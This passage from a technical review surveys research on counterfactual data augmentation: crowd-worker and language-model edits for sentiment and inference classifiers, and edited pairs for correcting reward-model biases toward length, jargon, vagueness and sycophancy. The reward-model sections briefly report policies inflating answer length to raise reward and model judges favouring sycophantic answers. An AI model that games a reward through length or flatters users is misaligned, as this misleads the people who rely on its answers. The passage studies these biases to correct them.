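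To compare the methods, Feder and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew the exact counterfactuals. Each example had one of two labels, one of eight cue values, 10 numbers that depended on the label and 300 that depended on the cue. An exact edit shifted the 300 numbers by the full difference between two cue values. A corrupted edit shifted them by a random fraction of that difference, centred on λ, so at λ = 0.2 the average edit went a fifth of the way. The researchers then tested the classifiers on data in which cue and label were unrelated.

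With 600 training examples, corrupted edits did more damage the more strongly the cue and label were correlated in training. But even at λ = 0.2 and with a strong correlation, training on the edited data was more accurate than reweighting. A second experiment kept the correlation strong and increased the number of examples. The accuracy of classifiers trained on corrupted edits levelled off, but reweighting kept improving and eventually became more accurate than training on the λ = 0.2 edits. The best result in this experiment was 84.9%, for λ = 0.3 with 1,999 examples, well below the 93.4% reached by the ideal classifier, which used only the 10 real numbers.

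These results favour reweighting when a developer has only poor edits but plenty of data, including many examples that go against the cue. They favour editing when such examples are rare. The main results cover only one kind of corruption, in which an edit goes in the right direction but stops early. A real rewriter can also change something it should have left alone.

Feder and colleagues tested counterfactual edits on restaurant reviews, using GPT-4 to write the edits. They selected the training reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the overall rating, then changed that correlation at test time. A classifier trained on the unedited reviews reached 64% accuracy, and reweighting raised this to 68%. Rewrites based on carefully matched reviews raised it to 75%. When GPT-4 instead imitated a randomly chosen review, accuracy fell to 62%, which was worse than not editing.

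### Do editors change the right words?

The theory assumes that editors change the real features and leave the cues alone. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in 1,700 original film reviews with random ones. If the words that crowd workers had edited carry the real features, replacing them should force a classifier to rely on cues, and its accuracy should fall most on reviews of things other than films. Replacing the remaining words instead should have the opposite effect.

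The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses, where guessing would score 50%. The classifiers are a support vector machine (a simple model that works from word frequencies) and BERT (a pretrained language model).

| Words replaced in training | Simple model, films | Simple model, Yelp | BERT, films | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
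| All the words that workers edited | 76.7 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| All the other words | 78.0 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

On film reviews, the two kinds of noise did similar damage. On Yelp, only noise in the edited words reduced both classifiers almost to guessing, even though a typical review had far fewer edited words than other words. The evidence for the other half of the prediction was weaker. Replacing all the other words slightly improved the simple model on Yelp but lowered BERT's accuracy by more than 13 points. Replacing just a tenth of them did improve BERT's accuracy there, to 85.4%.

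In a similar experiment on sentence pairs, annotators had highlighted the words that explained each label. After the researchers replaced those words, BERT scored 53.3% on sentence pairs from another dataset, compared with 70.8% after they replaced the other words. But they had selected pairs with many highlighted words, so the lower score also reflects more noise. When they used pairs with roughly equal numbers of highlighted and other words, the gap narrowed from 17.5 points to 7.3.

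These experiments are evidence that people can find the words whose meaning carries over to new settings. They don't show that edited pairs remove a cue, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts, with and without noise.

Kaushik and colleagues also compared the workers' edits with those of four automatic systems for reversing a review's sentiment. They added each set of edits to the original reviews, trained four types of classifier on the combined data, and tested them on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts. Classifiers trained with the workers' edits did better than those trained on an equal amount of unedited data in all 12 comparisons. The paper describes the automatic edits as often helpful too, but in its results they did worse than unedited data in 40 of 48 comparisons. Those systems date from 2017 to 2020 and rewrote reviews sentence by sentence, so current language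 models may do much better.

### New cues from the editing itself

Editing can also introduce cues that the original data didn't have. If editors always reverse the label by inserting "not", a model can learn to rely on "not" and ignore the rest. Joshi and He found a milder form of this in sentence pairs edited by crowd workers, where the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and the contradiction label.

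*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes how an editor's habits become cues. Suppose a word should be equally common under both labels, but editors discard a fraction r of the negative drafts that contain it and start again. The word then appears under a positive label 1/(2 − r) of the time, or 56% if r is 0.2. Collecting more edits from the same people makes this imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. Using many editors helps if their habits are unrelated. A developer who has one language model write all the edits loses that protection, because the whole dataset has one editor's habits.

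Gardner and colleagues also show that, under strong independence assumptions, the edited examples will have no single-word cues if half the edits change the label. Their evidence comes from two of the contrast sets built in 2020. In BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading task, 43% of the edits that a typical word appeared in changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. Every edit to the IMDb film reviews changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many single-word cues as the originals.

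This appears to contradict Joshi and He, whose edits always change the label, because Gardner and colleagues examine only the edited examples. If every edit reverses the label, any cue that survives is paired with the opposite label in the copies, so its effect cancels out only when the originals are included too. In the three-feature example, training only on copies with r₁ and r₂ edited gives length a weight of −0.25. A developer who uses only label-changing edits therefore needs to train on equal numbers of originals and copies.

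Reward models face a version of this risk when a rewriter inserts errors into good answers. The original is always the preferred answer, so any trace of the rewriter identifies the worse one. For example, GPT-4o tends to correct typos, which could teach a reward model to prefer answers with typos. To prevent this, the developer can have the rewriter repair bad answers as often as it spoils good ones, or put both answers through the rewriter, as RATE does for measurement.

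A rewriter can also remove information that the label depends on. In an example from Feder and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote an invented hospital note in another doctor's style. The original described a man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, and the new version mentions the pneumonia but not the hypertension. The new note would be a good training example for a pneumonia classifier, but a hypertension classifier would be trained on a positive label that nothing in the note supports.

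One response is to repeat the editing, as in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025), which starts from automatic edits that leave a lot of unwanted information in the data. On six human-written datasets and two written by language models, repeated editing weakened the spurious signals while the intended one remained strongly linked to the label. However, the procedure preserves one target signal, so a developer who wants an overseer to judge both accuracy and relevance would still have to make sure that neither is lost.

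## Did edited examples make language classifiers more robust?

In the linear model, complete edits slightly lower a classifier's accuracy where the cue still holds and raise it by more where the cue reverses. The first large experiments on real text, by Kaushik and colleagues in 2019, showed much the same pattern. Later studies tested how much of the gain came from the editing rather than from having more data, and their results were less favourable.

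### The first experiments

Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb and paid crowd workers $0.65 for each revision, which took about five minutes in pilot tests. The researchers read every revised review, rejected about 2%, and ended up with 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine and BERT on the original and revised test reviews.

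| Training reviews | Simple model, original | Simple model, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

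The simple model did no better than guessing on revised reviews when it was trained only on originals, and its accuracy dropped even more when it was trained only on revisions and tested on originals. BERT's accuracy dropped much less, perhaps because it had already been trained on a great deal of other text. Compared with training on 3,400 originals, training on the combined set lowered each model's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points and raised accuracy on revised reviews by 33 points for the simple model and 9 points for BERT. Both models remained well below the accuracy they reached with the combined set on revised reviews, even when trained on 19,000 originals.

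The test on revised reviews makes the method look better than it is, though, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions. A classifier could improve partly by learning how these workers write. BERT could tell an original review from a revised one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Texts from other sources are a fairer test. Training BERT on the combined set instead of the same number of unedited reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of classifier and these three sources, the classifier trained on the combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

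The second dataset came from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Workers rewrote one sentence at a time to fit each of the two other labels, which gave four edited pairs for every original. Three other workers checked each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had roughly 8,300 pairs, including the originals.

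| Training pairs for BERT | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300, originals and revisions | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The edits clearly weakened one known cue, the wording of SNLI's hypotheses, which often reveals the label. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 60.2% accuracy after training on 8,300 original pairs. It reached only 44.0% after training on the mixed set, in which the same hypothesis appears with different premises and labels. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%.

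### The same amount of ordinary data

Adding revisions to a training set introduces edited pairs and also makes the set several times larger, so a gain in accuracy could come from either change. The size-matched row in the table above helps separate them by showing the effect of adding the same number of new, unedited pairs. On revised hypotheses, adding revisions to the 1,670 originals raised BERT's accuracy by 10.1 points, while adding unedited pairs raised it by 6.6, so about two thirds of the gain was available without any editing. On revised premises, adding revisions raised accuracy by 24.9 points, while adding unedited pairs raised it by only 4.9.

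Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, applied this control to the harder question of whether the edits help on text from other sources. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, on each of three sets: the 8,300 original and revised pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew the ordinary sample five times and ran 20 training runs in each round, with varied settings. They then tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten other sources.

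Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the improvement over the originals came from more varied language. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, twice as many as the originals, but the ordinary set of the same size contained 60,200. Minimal edits repeat most of their source text, so each one adds fewer new phrases than a new example.

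On one test, the classifier trained on edited pairs scored lower than both of the others, including the one trained on a fifth as many examples. The test adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which inserts a negation without changing the correct label. Joshi and He later confirmed the loss, reporting 49.6% for edited data and 57.5% for the same amount of unedited data. The likely cause, which Huang and colleagues had suspected, is that negation words are more strongly linked to the "contradiction" label in the edited pairs.

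Huang and colleagues assume that editing a sentence pair takes a worker about as long as writing a new one. If so, a developer with a fixed budget has no obvious reason to buy edits for training. This practical argument against edits would weaken if they became much cheaper than new labeled examples.

In the size-matched test on outside data, the gains held for film reviews but not for sentence pairs. A likely reason is that a reviewer's opinion depends on relatively few kinds of words, whereas a contradiction can depend on a verb, a number, a place or almost anything else. The workers' edits to sentence pairs would therefore have covered a smaller share of what matters.

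### Edits that do not transfer

Joshi and He tested this explanation by using automatic rules to sort the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. They trained a comparison model on the same number of unedited pairs. Each column of the table shows results for one type of test edit, and each score is an average over five runs.

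| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Number word | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised scores on insertions by 4 points but lowered them by 14 on negation and 7 on word swaps. Some scores varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Training on phrase swaps transferred best to other kinds of edits, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of them.

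On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, however, training on word swaps improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, including a rise from 69.0% to 80.8% on phrase swaps. But only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the classifier could also learn what the edits left out from thousands of ordinary questions.

In another experiment, Joshi and He kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Increasing the amount of edited data worked less well. Edited data beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, its benefit levelled off, apparently because the workers kept making the same kinds of change, while more unedited data continued to improve the classifier.

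The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the full edited set and 59.7% with unedited data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them. The stronger model could already learn more from ordinary examples, so it had less to gain from the edits.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

It is hard to tell why a given number of edits to real text is too few, because nobody can list all the text's features. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) instead used artificial data, in which each input was a sequence of ten numbers. The label was "yes" if the sequence had some real feature, such as two equal numbers side by side, and the cue was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. Each of the 200,000 starting examples had both the cue and the real feature, or neither.

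They then added up to 100,000 "cue-only" sequences, which contain a 2 but not the real feature and are labeled "no", and up to 100,000 "feature-only" sequences, which contain the real feature but no 2 and are labeled "yes". They trained 1,191 small networks on different mixtures, for four real features of increasing difficulty.

Small numbers of counterexamples often made performance worse. At first the networks used the number 2 as a cue, answering "yes" if a sequence contained it and "no" otherwise. After sequences with the real feature but no 2 were added, the networks began to answer "yes" even without a 2, whether or not the real feature was present. They had still not learned the real feature. Accuracy rose on all four combinations of cue and feature only when there were more than roughly 2,000 counterexamples, about 1% of the training data.

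The number of cue-only examples needed depended strongly on how hard the real feature was to extract. Jha and colleagues measured this difficulty by training a network to detect each feature and counting the bits needed to encode the labels using that network. Detecting a 1 anywhere in the sequence took about 280 bits, while detecting two equal numbers in a row took about 250,000. For the easy feature, the networks learned the right rule even when the cue and the feature occurred together 10,000 times for every cue-only example. For the hard feature, even at a ratio of one to one, the networks could stop relying on the cue and still fail to use the real feature properly.

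The two kinds of counterexample also had different effects. Cue-only sequences taught the networks not to answer "yes" just because a 2 was present, but had no significant effect on their ability to recognise the real feature without a 2. For the hardest feature, when the data contained ten or fewer feature-only sequences, cue-only sequences did not help the networks recognise the feature without a 2, however many were added.

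Inserting an error into a long, accurate answer produces a cue-only example, while correcting a short, inaccurate one produces a feature-only example. A developer who makes only the first kind of edit may therefore get a reward model that stops rewarding length but is no better at recognising accuracy in short answers. These networks were trained from scratch, so the thresholds may not hold for a pretrained model, which may already represent the feature that the developer wants it to use.

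### Training on the link between the pair

Ordinary training shuffles the originals and the copies together, so the model gets no information about which examples belong to the same pair. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, added a term to the loss that uses this link:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × [1 − cos(g, x′ − x)]

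Here x and x′ are the numerical representations of a text and its edited copy, and λ is the weight of the new term. The gradient g is the direction in which a small change to x would raise the classifier's output fastest. If x is a negative review and x′ is its positive revision, x′ − x is the direction of the edit. The cosine is 1 when g points the same way, so the added term is smallest when the classifier is most sensitive to what the editor changed. If the word "horror" is in both versions, it adds little to x′ − x, and the term penalizes sensitivity to it.

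The table shows accuracy on outside data. As a check, Teney and colleagues also applied the new term to randomly matched examples.

| Test data | Unedited training data | With edits | With edits and the new term | New term with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Twitter posts | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
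| MNLI sentence pairs | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

For sentiment, the new term added a further 0.8 to 2.3 points. Pairing examples at random ruined the classifier on two of the three datasets, so the correct pairing mattered. The sentence-pair result is weaker. The edits alone lowered the MNLI score by 3.6 points, and the new term recovered slightly more than that, but random pairing also recovered most of the loss. Much of the improvement may therefore come from constraining the gradient in any way. The classifiers were simple and had little training data. The new term also adds two backward passes to each training step.

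*SALAD* (2025) also uses pairs, and a language model writes the copies. It trains the classifier by contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent an example differently from its label-changed copy.

### Wider edits from language models

If the trouble with human edits was that workers kept making the same changes, a machine might supply more variety. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, found that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had narrow habits of its own. Asked to reverse "My taxes are $135", it wrote "My taxes are not $135." Their method, CORE, first gives the model other people's words to work with:

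1. A search model looks through 7 to 8 million sentences for ones that resemble the original but suggest the opposite label. The researchers trained it on human-edited pairs for film reviews and on hypotheses with opposite labels for sentence pairs, with paraphrases as examples of what not to retrieve.
2. A program extracts keywords from the retrieved sentences.
3. GPT-3 receives the original, the keywords, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers, and writes the edit.

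For the tax sentence, this produced "My taxes are probably over $135." Dixit and colleagues trained DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, on the full set of IMDb training reviews plus about 1,700 such edits, which made up roughly 7% of the data. In the table, SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and the last column shows accuracy on the IMDb contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues built.

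| Added to the IMDb reviews | SST-2 | Twitter posts | Yelp | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Amazon film reviews | 73.2 | 69.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| CORE edits | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

CORE raised accuracy on SST-2 by 6.2 points and beat the workers' revisions on all three outside datasets, but not on the contrast sets, where people had written the test edits. The size-matched control is less convincing than it looks because the added unedited reviews came from Amazon and lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points, so they were a poor substitute for more reviews of the original kind.

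For sentence pairs the control was stronger, because Dixit and colleagues compared CORE with an equal number of new pairs from WaNLI, a dataset built with human checking. The largest gain was on HANS, a test designed to defeat classifiers that assume a sentence follows whenever it shares most of its words with the premise. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.6% with CORE and to 70.9% with WaNLI, but fell to 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits. On SNLI, WaNLI did slightly better than CORE. CORE's advantage over good ordinary data was therefore small and depended on the test.

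The researchers checked a sample of CORE's edits by hand and found that about 40% had the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues take the gains as evidence that variety can outweigh label errors. But the edits were a small share of the film-review data, so their wrong labels affected only about 3% of it. A developer who relied more heavily on edits could not assume that label errors would do as little harm.

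*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that an edit be minimal. Its program extracts the things a sentence is about, such as the film and its plot devices, but not the words that express an opinion. A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment then generates a new sentence, and the decoding procedure steers it toward mentioning those things. In one variant, the new sentence also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original.

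In the fairest comparison, every training set had 8,173 sentences, including 2,203 counterfactuals if the method used them. Sentences with the neutral opening raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon reviews and from 86.9% to 90.0% on the contrast sets, but made almost no difference on Yelp. They did as well as the crowd workers' revisions on Amazon but worse on Twitter posts (78.7% versus 80.3%). Accuracy on SST-2 also rose, from 90.3% to 92.0%, but GPT-2 had been trained on the two sentiments using SST-2, including its test sentences, which may explain part of the gain.

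Looser rewriting helped only up to a point. Without the required content, the method produced new sentences of the opposite sentiment, which worked less well on every test except the ordinary IMDb one. Among rewrites of the same originals, those closer to the original did better on contrast sets and Amazon reviews. Producing more rewrites per sentence kept raising accuracy on the contrast sets but not on Amazon. Joshi and He had found a similar pattern with human edits. In a check of 50 rewrites, only about half had changed the sentiment.

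### Tests with newer language models

Newer models write more fluently, and researchers have continued to loosen the limits on edits. In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) have a language model break a text into short statements of subject, predicate and object, change the statements that determine the label, keep those that contain suspected cues, and write a new text from the result. They identify important words by a vote among several classifiers, because different classifiers rely on different words. On IMDb, fewer than 10% of the most important words were common to all four classifiers they examined. They report that the method beat other forms of augmentation in most of their tests on sentiment and sentence pairs.

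Prompting newer models for edits has not reliably improved classifiers. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models, with 7, 27 and 70 billion parameters, edit sentence pairs and topic-labeled sentences in six languages, then added the edits to the training data for a multilingual version of BERT. When the original sentence pairs were all in English, the edits raised English accuracy from 68.7% to between 69.9% and 71.7% but lowered Arabic accuracy by 2 to 5 points. When the originals covered all six languages, accuracy on sentence pairs rose slightly in most languages but fell by 1 to 4 points in Swahili. The comparison models received no extra data in place of the edits, so even the gains may partly reflect a larger training set.

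The models often only inserted "not", the same habit that had strengthened the negation cue in the crowd workers' edits. Many topic edits changed the classifier's prediction without changing the true topic, so they entered the training data with the wrong label. Removing copies that were identical to the original or in the wrong language improved the results overall. *iFlip* shows that repeated feedback can nearly double how often an edit changes a classifier's prediction, but an edit can do this without changing the correct label.

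*Macro* (2026) reports similar results for topic classification. Plain edits by a 12-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two datasets, while edits from a model trained to write counterfactuals raised it slightly on both. Ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the possible improvement.

The early warnings about narrow edits, wrong labels and diminishing returns therefore still apply to machine-written data. It is less clear whether they apply equally when the classifier is a large language model, since nearly all of these experiments trained much smaller models. *COFFEQA* (October 2026) noted that using counterfactual augmentation to fine-tune large language models had still received little attention.

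## Can a reward model be taught to ignore a cue we can name?

Correcting a reward model for one known cue should be easier than making a classifier robust in general, because the developer can aim every edit at that cue. Length is an obvious first cue to try because a program can measure it. An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), also showed how much can depend on length. The researchers trained policies against reward models for three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

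To find out where the higher scores came from, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score rose within each band. Increases within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model.

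Singhal and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by changing their training data. One method, balancing, deleted pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. Another added random pairs, in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different question. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy (guessing scores 50%), followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

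| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets, but on WebGPT the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing. On Stack, the judges preferred the policy trained on the balanced model to the standard one 57% of the time, and its answers were much shorter. On RLCD, they preferred it only 44% of the time.

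### Five cues and two measures

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs instead, and extended the question to five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They tested each cue on 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers. The sycophancy questions all express an opinion, and the vagueness questions are about research on language processing.

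GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote the answer twice, following the RATE procedure, to give one version with the cue and one without. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers voted on vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise.

They compared these votes with reward models' scores using two measures. Let Δsᵢ be the score of the version with the cue minus that of the version without it, and let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority preferred the version with the cue and 0 otherwise. The function 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

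skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ |

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the cue, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If, of 100 pairs, the model prefers the longer version only in the first 50 and people prefer it only in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

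Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of test pairs on average. They disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness but on 12.6% for structure, because people liked lists about as much as the models did. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The difference in length between two answers correlated at 0.67 with the models' preferences and −0.09 with people's. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges had a different weakness. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

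Imbalances in the training data could explain the bias towards only two of the five cues, lists and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained the cue, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time for lists and 54.4% for jargon. The data slightly favoured shorter answers, with the chosen answer longer in 44.6% of pairs and shorter in 51.6%. It strongly disfavoured vagueness, since the chosen answer was the only vague one in 2.1% of pairs and the rejected answer was in 45.8%.

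The models' preference for vague answers must therefore have another source, possibly the edits themselves. The paper's example of a vague answer is a bulleted list of eight topics, so a reward model that favors lists would score it higher whether or not it favors vagueness.

### The training recipe

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues did the following for each cue:

1. They labeled both answers in the original training pairs for the cue, using a token count for length and language-model prompts for cues such as jargon.
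2. They kept pairs in which neither answer had the cue.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the cue.
4. They paired the original chosen answer with this rewrite and labeled the chosen answer as the winner.
5. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples in which the cue appeared at its usual rate, to keep the new data from drifting too far from the old.
6. They fine-tuned the existing reward models on the result for three passes.

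This took only 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per cue. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration. The last column shows agreement among the three voters, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%.

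| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Voter agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74.1% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 80.7% |

The whole improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration got worse for sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%) and structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%). According to the paper, the training overcorrected. The models had already preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did and lists about as often, so reducing both preferences moved the models away from the human votes.

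The intervals for length, sycophancy and structure all include zero, so these changes could be due to chance. The calculation treats the verdicts before and after training as separate samples, even though they concern the same pairs. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. Low agreement among the voters is a more basic limit. Three people choosing at random would score 75% on the agreement measure, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. Agreement on length and sycophancy was no higher than that, so the majority vote on any single pair is weak evidence of which version is better.

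The figures for length and jargon suggest that the models learned a general penalty on each cue more than an ability to detect when it is out of place. If every changed verdict on length moved from the longer version to the shorter one, a fall of 15.2 points in skew and 3.4 in miscalibration means that, in every 100 pairs, about nine verdicts came into line with the human majority and six went out of line. About 61% of the changes were therefore correct. People preferred the shorter version in about 66% of pairs, so switching verdicts at random would have done at least as well. For jargon, the same calculation gives 83%, against 79% for random switching.

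Training one model on all three cues together, with 500 edited pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, worked about as well as training on each cue separately. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, jargon skew from 47.5% to just over 23% (compared with 20.9% for people) and vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively. RewardBench scores barely changed after single-cue training and fell by about 0.9% on average after joint training, so the correction did little visible damage to general ability. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on any of the corrected models.

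### What a mixed pair can teach

In these training pairs, the winning answer was already better before GPT-4o edited the losing one. The two answers therefore differ in both quality and the cue, and the label doesn't show which difference matters.

Suppose a reward model's score is w_q × quality + w_c × cue. The chosen answer is one unit better than the rejected answer, and only the rejected answer has been rewritten to include the cue, so the difference in scores is d = w_q − w_c. The loss, −log σ(d), depends only on this difference, and each training step raises w_q and lowers w_c by the same amount. If training starts at w_q = 1 and w_c = 0.5 and continues until d reaches 2.5, it ends at w_q = 2 and w_c = −0.5. The model now gives more weight to quality, but it has also gone from rewarding the cue to penalizing it.

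Unlike a tie label, this loss does not make w_c stop at zero. Training on mixed pairs can also change w_c too little. If the model already gives quality a weight of 5, it gets the pair right by a wide margin, so the loss is about 0.01 and w_c barely moves.

A control fine-tuned on the same pairs without the added cue would help separate the two lessons. If miscalibration fell nearly as far, the improvement would be due mainly to extra training in judging quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

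Their design does make the labels more reliable. A worse answer with added jargon is very likely still worse, whereas a tie label is wrong whenever the rewriter adds something useful. GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answers in training but both versions in the test, so a model that had only learned to penalize GPT-4o's habits would have gained nothing. However, GPT-4o produced the jargon and vagueness in both training and test, so the results may not carry over to jargon or vagueness written by people.

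### Varying length and content separately

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) avoids mixed pairs by making two kinds of edit. For a pair in which a long answer A beat a shorter answer B, GPT-4o-mini writes A′, which keeps A's meaning but is as long as B. It also writes A″, which is as long as A but has worse content, for example with a detail missing.

The researchers first looked for length bias using the edits that keep the meaning. A small reference model scored the original pair and then the edited versions. They counted a pair as biased if the model's ranking of the two answers reversed in more than half of these comparisons. By this measure, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were biased, though the researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer.

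Each biased pair then gave two training comparisons, one in which B beats A′ and one in which A beats A″. The lengths in each comparison are roughly equal, so length can't explain the label. The training set had 412,286 such comparisons, hundreds of times as many as Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

The second label is fairly reliable, since the editor made A″ worse on purpose. The first is more doubtful because it reverses the dataset's original preference for A based on the output of a 3-billion-parameter model, assuming that this model judges content once the lengths match. If the model has another bias, or if shortening A removed something valuable, the training data will contain the error.

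The table compares the original reward model, the same model after training on the edited pairs, and ODIN, an earlier method that gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality. The second column covers pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the much shorter answer. Kim and colleagues trained policies with these reward models, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred each policy's answers to Llama-2-7B-chat's, adjusted for length.

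| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy when the shorter answer is better | Policy's adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6% | 24.9% | 19.0% |
| Trained on edited pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 12.2% |

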